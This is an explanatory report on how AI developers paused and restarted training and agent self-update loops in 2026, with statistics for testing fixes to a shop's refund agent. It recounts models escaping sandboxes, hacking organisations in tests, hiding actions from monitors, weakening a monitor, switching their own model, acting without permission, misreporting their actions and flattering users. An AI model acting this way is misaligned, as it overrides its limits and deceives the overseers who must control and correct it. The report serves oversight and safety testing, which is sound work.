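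OpenAI requires its monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. From 7 August, it also applied the monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools, including outside training and evaluations.

OpenAI says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model to get output from it. Total training compute rises by less than 20%, because RL training uses some of its compute to generate the model's attempts and some to adjust the weights. If monitored inference makes up a share $s$ of a run's compute, monitoring adds about $0.2s$ to the total. If that share were 60% (an invented figure), monitoring would add 12%. OpenAI says the amount of extra compute varies substantially between workloads.

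### What Anthropic stopped

In mid-August, Anthropic was still arguing that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses.

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found that Claude hacked three organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that Anthropic then stopped external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its in-house tests. It also paused higher-risk RL environments (simulated tasks, with tools and scoring, in which a model practises) for several weeks.

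Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August. Some high-risk environments stayed off until somebody could review them by hand or update their monitoring. Anthropic told Mills and Sabin that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Their article says most of the paused activity had resumed but doesn't give a restart date for the external evaluations.

Pausing evaluations and pausing RL environments address different risks. An evaluation can cause harm while it is running, but it doesn't normally change the model. An RL environment can cause harm and also change the model, because a model that gets a high score by breaking out of one task becomes more likely to break out of the next. That change gave Anthropic a stronger reason to stop the dangerous environments than the risk of another break-in during training.

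Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams paused new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its old job. This resembles Google's change freezes, in which engineers halt new features to work on reliability. Anthropic was thus willing to make a return to normal work depend on set criteria, at least for its staff.

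### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again after an incident on 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet from a restricted training environment and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's incident report and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) both connect the pause to this escape. The cause was easy to misread at the time because the announcement came hours after OpenAI had disclosed separate, unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites over the summer, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

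The dates support TechSpot's account. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, five days before the disclosure about government websites.

When OpenAI announced the pause, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. These tests were a necessary exception to the pause, because OpenAI was using its strongest models to look for weaknesses in those models' containment.

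The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI patched software, restricted its networks further, and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting a model down. The shutdown improvements probably mattered, because TechSpot reported that a kill switch had failed in the September incident.

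OpenAI says its tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a route that takes some effort to find, or one that agents could use easily but not secretly. The claim is also about the defences around a model, so it doesn't establish that the model had become less inclined to escape.

The pause had therefore ended by 1 October, but OpenAI didn't publish its account of the restart until 23 October. For three weeks, outsiders had no published evidence to help them judge the decision to restart.

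The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Their review was separate from the September tests, so it doesn't establish whether OpenAI was right to restart. But it shows how a monitor could miss an action and so never start the 30-minute clock.

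### A rejected model and a delay without an incident

Separately from the pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI says that this model was not one of those whose training it had paused.

GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In terms of the update formula, GPT-6.1 Astra was a candidate that failed the gate, so GPT-6 Astra stayed in service. OpenAI could still use the same base model for further training.

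This decision is the most relevant here to ordinary updates, because OpenAI compared a candidate with the version in use, found that it did worse on safety, and didn't release it. But OpenAI's staff were deciding on a major new model, and there may be nobody to raise such a concern when an automatic gate handles dozens of small changes a day.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*). Smaller internal research continued, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*,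 2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

At the same time, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successors. This slows the loop in which each model improves the next. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, and UNN attributes the gap to commercial pressure. Its usefulness depends on whether Anthropic spends the 14 days looking for faults.

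### When is it safe to resume?

Companies have been more specific about when to stop than about when to restart. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". That rule applied to Astra. But OpenAI had not published the requirements of a Critical standard, so OpenAI itself decides when the safeguards are good enough for work to resume.

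The company's Safety and Security Committee can review such a decision, which is better than leaving it to the team that wants to restart. But even if the committee follows the procedure perfectly, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards are adequate.

The return of the long-running model, which OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, has the same weakness. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low severity but published no standard for how many misses, or how serious, would have kept the model out of use.

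If the shop promises to switch its update loop back on "when the agent is safe", the accountant has no way to object to the restart. If it promises instead that the agent must first handle a fixed set of old conversations without an unauthorised refund, she can ask for the results. That promise could still be a poor one, but she can argue about whether the set is large enough.

OpenAI's published controls address part of the objection. In August, OpenAI named concrete requirements for isolation, network access and monitoring, and said which models they covered. An auditor with access could check whether a workload met them. OpenAI's other condition, "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", is harder to check without knowing how much evidence is enough.

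OpenAI published some evidence about Astra before its release. One evaluation, which drew on the Hugging Face incident, measured whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it covers a fault OpenAI already knew about. The evaluation was also OpenAI's own, and *Path to Astra* doesn't say what result would have blocked the release.

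Leaving some conditions open is defensible. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws during the September pause, which a checklist from 20 September would have missed. A company can still add conditions as it learns more and publish the full list before it restarts, but OpenAI published its account after it restarted.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that both companies' pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs slowdowns that are predictable and verifiable, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic once had a commitment of this kind, to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it withdrew the commitment in February 2026, months before the incidents.

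### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September, while its September pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed a more formal way to decide whether to continue training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous for AI as those already used in aviation and nuclear power.

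Much like the 30-minute rule, a safety case reverses the burden of proof. The developer has to argue that continuing is acceptable, and a critic can attack a particular step in the argument. For an RL run, one step might be that the model can't reach the internet, supported by break-out tests. Another might be that the monitor would catch an attempt to do so.

OpenAI's proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends that developers clean their training data and make sure models aren't rewarded for cheating. Developers should also use versions of the model from the current training run to attack its sandbox, after analysing whether that is safe, and store agent transcripts where nobody can alter them. OpenAI also recommends an alert that can call a person and automatically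 pause the affected run, which goes further than its August arrangement.

One recommendation relevant to exit conditions is that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further training, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass every other check. A blocking threshold is also the kind of condition the Critical standard lacked. But outsiders can use it to judge a restart only if the developer publishes both the threshold and the result.

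OpenAI limited the proposal to RL training, so it doesn't cover models that staff or customers use. By November, OpenAI had gone somewhat further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases, trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee. This clarifies who can review a decision, but reviewers still need a standard for judging it.

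On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a defined capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor what the models do. The proposal doesn't specify how the requirement would be enforced. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published values for this measure come from internal code and that third parties can't verify them.

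### Unreleased models and deployed agents

None of the company statements or news reports about these pauses documents a freeze on the automatic update loop of an agent in public use. Such freezes may well have happened, since a company that switches off a nightly memory update for a week has little reason to announce it, and customers might not notice. The withdrawal of the overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 did affect a product, but it reversed a change that engineers had designed, not an automatic update.

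The pauses show that a large developer can stop updating some models while it keeps serving customers with others. That was fairly easy here because the paused models had no customers. At Cursor, the model in training is also the model in use. At one release every five hours, an 11-day pause could prevent up to 52 releases. Cursor could keep serving the last version, but it would have to decide whether that version was safe to leave running, a decision OpenAI didn't face with its unreleased model.

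The causes differ too. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that research settings are unlike those where customers use its products, partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training. Several of the incidents also happened in tests where developers had deliberately removed safeguards. Isolating an agent from the internet wouldn't help if it had learned a bad refund policy from satisfied customers.

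The method of restarting applies better to the shop, which can also keep every update process off until somebody has cleared it, restart the least dangerous one first, and let a person stop it again if they suspect a problem. The shop has fewer processes to check than OpenAI, but it also has to deal with memories from real conversations, which an RL pause does not affect.

OpenAI has added one of its new controls to a released product. Its monitoring can stop a task if Astra appears to be doing something unauthorised, and users of ChatGPT or Codex, its coding agent, may then have to review the action before the task continues. A monitor like this might interrupt the shop's agent before it paid a wrongful refund, but it wouldn't stop the nightly loop from learning from refunds the agent had already paid.

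## How a fix is tested and updating restarted

By the middle of the next week, the shop has traced the wrongful refunds to Monday's note. An engineer deletes the note and everything the loop derived from it. She also instructs the agent to look for a scanned return in the order system before requesting a refund, and to pass the case to a colleague if there isn't one. The payment system now rejects any refund that has neither a scanned return nor a staff member's approval. That block protects the shop's money if the instruction fails but could also hide the failure, so the tests have to count the refunds the agent requests, not just those that go through.

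### Making the old version fail again

The engineer first has to reproduce the fault. She takes the copy saved on Thursday, connects it to simulated order and payment systems, and replays the conversations that ended in wrongful refunds. If the saved copy issues no wrongful refunds in this test, a good result from the repaired version doesn't show that the fix worked.

Suppose the old version requests a wrongful refund in 30% of runs. The chance that five independent runs all look fine is

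$$
(1-0.3)^5 \approx 0.17.
$$

So if a fix does nothing, five replays will still make it look successful about 17% of the time, and nine replays about 4% of the time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the problem to flaky tests in ordinary software, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the program. Programmers usually treat flakiness as a defect to remove. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a testing framework that treats variation in agents as normal and evaluates an agent by its results over many runs.

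In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse, but at first neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the faults to three changes that the company's engineers made between 4 March and 16 April. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

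One of the three was a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software should have cleared Claude's earlier reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. An unrelated change to the display also hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

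The shop could miss its fault in a similar way. Under Monday's note, the agent was to refund anyone who complains twice, so a test with a single complaint would never trigger the fault. The replay therefore needs the whole conversation, and the agent's memory and the order records as they were that day.

### Turning the incident into a test

The conversations that reproduce the fault become a regression test for every later version. The test checks that the agent never requests a refund without a scanned return or a colleague's approval. It can't compare the agent's answers with a fixed text because their wording differs each time. Checking a property that should hold in every run is called property-based testing, one of the methods that *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* suggests borrowing from ordinary software. Another is metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes the input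 and checks whether the result changes as it should. Altering the customer's name shouldn't affect whether the agent requests a refund, but adding a scanned return to the order should.

The engineer has read these conversations, so she may have fitted her instruction to them. A colleague who didn't work on the fix should write new cases and not show them to her. In these cases, a customer might complain in French, say the courier lost the parcel, or ask for a voucher instead of money. Microsoft recommends automated pattern analysis to find related variants, and the Coalition for Secure AI adds red-team exercises, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail.

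Some test customers must be entitled to a refund. Otherwise, an agent that sends every complaint to a colleague would get a perfect score, and the shop would discover the problem when its staff couldn't keep up.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the repaired agent makes no wrongful request in $n$ independent runs. Its true failure rate, $p$, may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean batch would happen only 5% of the time:

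$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.
$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the shop handles 2,000 complaints a month.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Wrongful requests a month at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 45% | 901 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
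| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

Even after 3,000 clean runs, there could still be two wrongful requests a month. A single failure in those runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%. If the engineer then changed the instruction, she would have a new version and have to start counting again.

She can reject a useless fix much sooner. *AgentAssay* adapts sequential testing, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once that evidence is strong enough. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the failure rate is still 30% or has fallen to 1%. Each clean run fits the 1% rate 1.4 times better than the 30% rate (0.99/0.70), while each wrongful request fits it 30 times worse. After nine clean runs, the results fit the 1% rate more than 20 times better. That is a good reason to continue testing, but it is far too little evidence to support a rate of 0.1%.

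These calculations fail if the runs aren't independent. The shop might have reached 3,000 by replaying 30 conversations 100 times each. Survey statisticians have an approximate correction for grouped data like this:

$$
n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.
$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per conversation and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same conversation. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 275 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If $\rho$ is 1, they are equivalent to only 30, and the bound is about 10%. A batch without failures gives no way to estimate $\rho$, so the cautious choice is to count conversations instead of runs. New conversations therefore add more information than extra replays. But even 3,000 different conversations can share a flaw, such as a model grader that doesn't count a voucher as a refund.

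Testing many fixes creates another problem. If each of 20 useless fixes has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

$$
1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.
$$

A language model can draft 20 fixes in minutes, so an automatic loop may well have this problem. The shop could make the test strict enough that a useless fix passes only once in 400 attempts, which reduces the 64% to about 5%. Or it could retest the winning fix on cases that weren't used to draft or test any of the 20.

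### What the fix breaks elsewhere

A fix can work and still do damage somewhere else. Another of the Claude Code changes was an instruction to write less, added because the new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, found no regressions and released it on 16 April. After the complaints, its engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

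A drop of a few percentage points in an agent's success rate is easy to miss. A tester needs about 3,800 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67%, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

OpenAI accepted a similar loss in October 2026. Its update to GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, made answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures. Answers to health questions became about 12% shorter, and the score on OpenAI's health test fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, even after an adjustment for length. The score on the harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

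The mental-health score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old score was equally uncertain, the fall is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so it probably wasn't due to chance. OpenAI said the new version still made fewer factual errors than the August model. But to judge a single update, the shop should compare it with the version it replaces.

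OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was less lazy than its predecessor. This improvement may be related to its failure to ask permission, since a model that gives up less easily may also be more likely to proceed without it.

The shop's fix could have a similar side effect. An agent that has learned to be careful about refunds may also become reluctant to replace a broken lamp. The wider tests should therefore cover replacements, privacy, legal information and speed as well as refunds.

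### Fixes that satisfy only the test

The regression test counts refund requests, so anything that reduces them improves the score. The agent might hand out vouchers instead, or promise that a colleague will pay. The shop should therefore also compare everything of value that the agent gives or promises customers with the parcels that reached the warehouse.

It can also test the two halves of the fix separately. The engineer can take out the new instruction, leave the bad notes deleted, and check whether the wrongful requests come back. If they do, something else in the agent is still causing them, and the instruction was only suppressing them. The repair would then depend on one sentence that a later update could remove.

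A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is in a test, so under OpenAI's safety-case proposal, developers would track how often this happens. The shop's tests could be easy to recognise if, for example, order numbers run in sequence, customers never make typing errors, and the payment system always responds instantly. In that case, 3,000 clean runs would support a low failure rate in tests but would be only weak evidence of how the model behaves with real customers. Using old conversations and realistic simulated tools makes recognition less likely but can't rule it out.

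The shop can compare test results with live results. Suppose the agent passes 3,000 tests and then makes three wrongful requests in its first 500 live complaints. If the true rate of wrongful requests were 0.1%, three or more would happen only about 1.4% of the time, so the tests probably missed something. The model may have detected that it was being tested and behaved differently, or real customers may be harder to deal with. The shop shouldn't rely on the test results until it knows the reason.

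### From copied traffic to full release

Before the repaired agent answers any customers, the shop can run it on copies of live conversations. The frozen agent, which still has no payment tool, talks to the customer and passes refund decisions to staff. The repaired agent receives the same messages, but the customer never sees its replies, and its tool calls reach only simulated systems. The shop can then compare the refunds the repaired agent would have requested with the ones that staff approved.

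A weakness of this method is that the customer is replying to the frozen agent, not the repaired one. If the repaired agent asks for a photograph and the frozen one doesn't, the customer's next message won't contain a photograph, and the rest of the conversation is poor evidence of how the repaired agent would perform. The comparison is most reliable up to the point where the two agents first act differently. Copied conversations also contain real names and addresses, so they need the same protection as the originals.

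A staged release starts the agent on a small share of real customers, perhaps 5%. If the shop gets 2,000 complaints a month, the agent would handle about 100 of them, or ten every three days. A fault that appears in 30% of complaints would almost certainly show up in the first ten, which limits the damage. But a staged release can't establish that a rare fault is gone. To support a failure rate below 0.1%, the agent would have to handle 3,000 complaints without a failure, which would take two and a half years at a 5% share.

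The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with verification criteria, closer monitoring and leadership approval at the key stages. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage. How long it should last depends on how long a mistake takes to appear. If customers have 14 days to return a parcel, the accountant can't be sure that every refund was justified until those 14 days have passed. A reasonable closing condition might be 30 days and 1,000 complaints without a wrongful request, whichever takes longer.

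### A bad update that users liked

OpenAI ran several of these tests on its April 2025 GPT-4o update and still had to withdraw it. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes in unusual detail how that happened.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model began to validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

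The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged flattery in the hands-on testing, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impression.

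The A/B test was not fully independent of the model's training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, to judge it. A model that had learned to please users would do well on such a test whether or not its answers were good for them. The shop would make the same mistake if it checked its repaired agent by asking customers how they liked the service, because customers dislike being told that a refund has to wait for a parcel.

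The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was a sensible stopgap while the weights that caused the flattery were still in service.

OpenAI then promised that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also added tests for flattery, planned an optional early trial for some users, and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

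OpenAI seems to have kept at least the last promise with the Luna update of October 2026, since it published the rise in factual errors. But Infobae cites a complaint by the AI news site Mixed that the release note contained no comparative results on flattery. OpenAI thus told users more about the update's side effects than about whether it worked.

One of the Claude Code changes was a mistake of judgement by Anthropic. The company's tests had shown that a lower default reasoning effort made the agent slightly less intelligent but much faster, and it thought users would accept the trade. They didn't, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days. It now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it wants more of its staff to use the version that customers have. It will gradually release changes that might make the agent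 less intelligent, with soak periods in which it observes a change before extending it to more users. Some users were unconvinced, including one quoted in Fortune (2026) who doubted that Anthropic had resolved every fault.

Engineers designed all of these updates. An automatic update loop could easily repeat OpenAI's error, because it has no expert tester to say that something feels off.

### An automatic version of the test

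Nobody at the shop will spend weeks testing every note once the loop is running again. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much shorter test that software can run without supervision. The system monitors an agent's scores during a task. If the scores stall or fall and a further check confirms a failure, the system saves the session. The agent then reads a notice about the failure and writes a rule to prevent it from happening again. A program that the agent can't edit decides whether the rule becomes permanent.

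The program prefers to decide by replay. It reruns up to three saved failures and up to two protected cases with the new rule in force. A protected case is an earlier session that scored well on at least one measure. For session $s_i$ and measure $j$, the change in score is

$$
\Delta_j(s_i) = m'_j(s_i) - m_j(s_i),
$$

where $m_j(s_i)$ is the original score and $m'_j(s_i)$ is the score with the rule. Scores run from 0 to 1. With $\hat{j}$ for the measure that the rule should improve, the software promotes the rule if

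$$
\Delta_{\hat{j}}(s_i) \ge 0.05 \text{ for at least one failure}
\quad\text{and}\quad
\Delta_j(s_i) > -0.05 \text{ for every } i \text{ and } j.
$$

The rule has to help with the original problem without noticeably worsening any measure in any replayed session, even if it brings large improvements elsewhere.

If replay is unavailable or inconclusive, the system uses a forward trial. The rule stays in force for the next three sessions, and the software promotes it if the failure disappears or its rate drops by at least five percentage points. When there are no earlier sessions to compare with, the system sets the earlier failure rate at 100%, which makes the trial very lenient. For example, if a fault appears in 30% of sessions and a rule does nothing about it, the rule still has a 97% chance of promotion, because it passes unless all three sessions fail. With an accurate earlier rate, that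 chance would be 34%.

Tayebati and colleagues tested the system with four models on three families of tasks, including simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Over 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the software rejected 1,062 (46%). It rejected 383 of these because of their replay results. Of those 383 rules, 211 (55%) had improved the result on the failure that prompted them but made a protected case worse, so a gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted them.

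Some of the 211 may be false alarms. Each rule is scored four ways in each of five sessions, so it has 20 chances to show a fall. If random variation alone caused a large enough fall in 5% of comparisons, and the comparisons were independent, a harmless rule would fail the test about 64% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because scores from the same session tend to move together, and one of the falls was 0.60, which is hard to explain by random variation. But Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often repeating the replay would give the same result. Wrongly rejecting a useful note would do the shop little harm.

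The system may also have missed harmful rules, because it replayed at most two protected cases and didn't choose the ones most relevant to the rule. On the command-line tasks, where replay was impossible, forward trials rejected nothing in any of the four runs. In part of the airline test, a wrongly set limit ended many replays before they reached the behaviour in question.

Agents with the system completed more of their tasks than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. The clearest gain was from 0.701 to 0.723. The experiment had no group of agents that kept every rule they wrote, so the gate's share of the gain is unknown. The system increased total cost by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times as long.

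In one run, rules that had passed separately seem to have done harm together. As the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, the agent went from performing slightly better than an unmodified copy to performing slightly worse. A further check replays all the saved cases with every active rule, but it didn't prevent this. It detects a drop of at least 0.05 in a single saved case, and the decline was smaller and spread over many tasks.

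Before using this method, the shop would have to run each new rule on a copy of the agent until the rule has passed its trial, because a rule under trial already affects the agent's behaviour. The shop would also need to add its own measure of unauthorised payments, because the scores measured how well agents completed tasks. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't trying to get around the gate.

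### The order in which updating restarts

A repaired agent can still have a faulty update loop. The shop's loop wrote Monday's note because its score rewarded closed cases, so the shop has to correct the score as well as the agent. The shop can then test the loop by running it repeatedly on saved data from the week of the incident and checking whether it drafts the refund rule again. If it doesn't draft the rule in 20 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that it will do so in any one run is still about 14%, which isn't low enough to let the loop work alone.

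The loop can instead restart in stages.

| Stage | What the loop may do | What the shop needs before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | Draft and score updates without applying them | The gate accepts none of 60 varied proposals that staff would reject |
| Approval one by one | Apply an update after a person has accepted it | A full watch period with no harmful update |
| One customer at a time | Save notes automatically if only that customer's conversations can retrieve them | No sign that these notes affect other customers |
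| Shared notes | Save them automatically after replay, a day's wait and a staged release | Steady results against the version that ended the incident |
| Prompts, then weights | Release changes automatically within agreed limits | This is the last stage |

Sixty proposals without a disagreement would put the gate's error rate below about 5%, provided the proposals are independent. The reviewers should not be the people who built the loop. Weights come last because they are the hardest part to inspect and undo. Many deployers will never reach that stage, and the shop would be wise to keep workflow code and payment rules under human control permanently.

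The loop should discard the drafts it made before the freeze, because they are based on the old score. It should use the refund conversations only with corrected scores.

The shop should also decide in advance what will trigger a new freeze, much as some regulators approve a plan for later changes before a product is released. An unauthorised payment or a change to the agent that no log entry explains should stop all updates at once. So should failing the refund test, since the current version has already passed it. If the provider replaces the model or anyone changes the evaluator, the update loop should go back to only proposing changes until the shop has repeated its tests.

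Other warnings are statistical, such as a rise in complaints or a gap between test results and live results. These will sometimes be false alarms, so the software could pause updates for a day while a person checks. The shop should also regularly compare the agent with the version that ended the incident and freeze updates if correct refusals have fallen by more than, say, two percentage points in total. If a bad update leads to a new freeze, the loop should go back to only proposing updates, whatever stage it had reached, because its gate let that update through.

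## Who may approve changes an agent makes to itself

The shop's plan for restarting its update loop relies on a person's approval at one stage and an automatic gate at a later one. It doesn't specify who that person is, what she may approve or who can overrule her. Proposing a change, testing it, approving it, deploying it and stopping it are separate powers. Before the incident, the shop's loop had the first four, although nobody at the shop had decided that it should.

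### Controls on the update loop

Gong and colleagues' September 2026 survey of self-improving systems begins with limits on what may change. A coding agent, for example, might be allowed to propose new skills but not to alter its security tests or widen its own permissions. The shop could let its loop write notes and draft prompt edits but give it no access to the refund limit, the regression tests or the logs. Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits, because a loop that can edit the prompt can also edit any rule written there. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that an agent in a test environment at the security lab Irregular changed its underlying model without anyone telling it to.

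The limits also cover what information the loop may save. If a customer writes that a manager has waived the need for a return, the loop shouldn't save that as a fact. Gong and colleagues raise a subtler version as an open problem. An agent that keeps earning good scores by trusting one colleague may start to treat familiarity as permission. The agent should therefore look up permissions in a system it can't edit, and never infer them from conversation or memory.

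Candidate changes then stay out of the live agent until they pass their tests. But Gong and colleagues point out that a passed test is only evidence for a decision and doesn't itself authorise anything. Suppose the loop proposes a £10 voucher for anyone whose parcel is late. Tests can show that the agent gives vouchers to the right customers, but somebody at the shop still has to decide whether to spend the money.

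Someone other than the agent proposing a change should decide whether to approve it. A separate approver can be very fast. *It Rewrote Itself* (lispmeister, 2026) describes an agent that, on 17 March 2026, made two private functions in its own source code public and wrote 63 lines of tests. A second agent, running outside the first one's container, ran 236 tests, asked a language model to review the change and merged it into the main version. The process took 56 seconds, and no person touched a file.

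Whether the second agent was an independent check is another matter. Gong and colleagues warn that a different verifier may have the same blind spots. Suppose each of two checks misses a harmful update with probability $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

$$
m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).
$$

If each check misses 10% of harmful updates ($m$ = 10%), two checks whose misses are unrelated will together miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 they miss 10%, so the second check adds nothing. For two agents built on the same model, the correlation may well be closer to 1 than to 0. The shop's accountant is much slower than either agent, but she knows which refunds the shop allows.

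Gong and colleagues also want a record that links each accepted update to its source, the test evidence, the approver, any change in permissions and everything that later depends on it. With it, the engineer could have looked up which conversations produced Monday's note and which skills the loop had derived from that note. An entry that reads "gate: passed" would have helped her little, because she also needed to know who had chosen closed cases as the score.

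Review should be stricter for updates that reach further, last longer or can spread, and strictest for changes to shared parts, evaluators and the update process. A bad repair skill affects the tasks that use it, but a bad change to the procedure that admits skills can let in many more bad skills. Someone whom the update can't replace must approve such changes. In the October incidents at OpenAI, agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken a monitor, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The shop should therefore list the files that a general instruction doesn't permit agents to change.

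Gong and colleagues propose these controls as principles and do not report testing them on a deployed agent. Programmers commonly have someone other than the author approve a change, but it's less clear how well this works when a program writes hundreds of changes a week.

### Signed batches and release records

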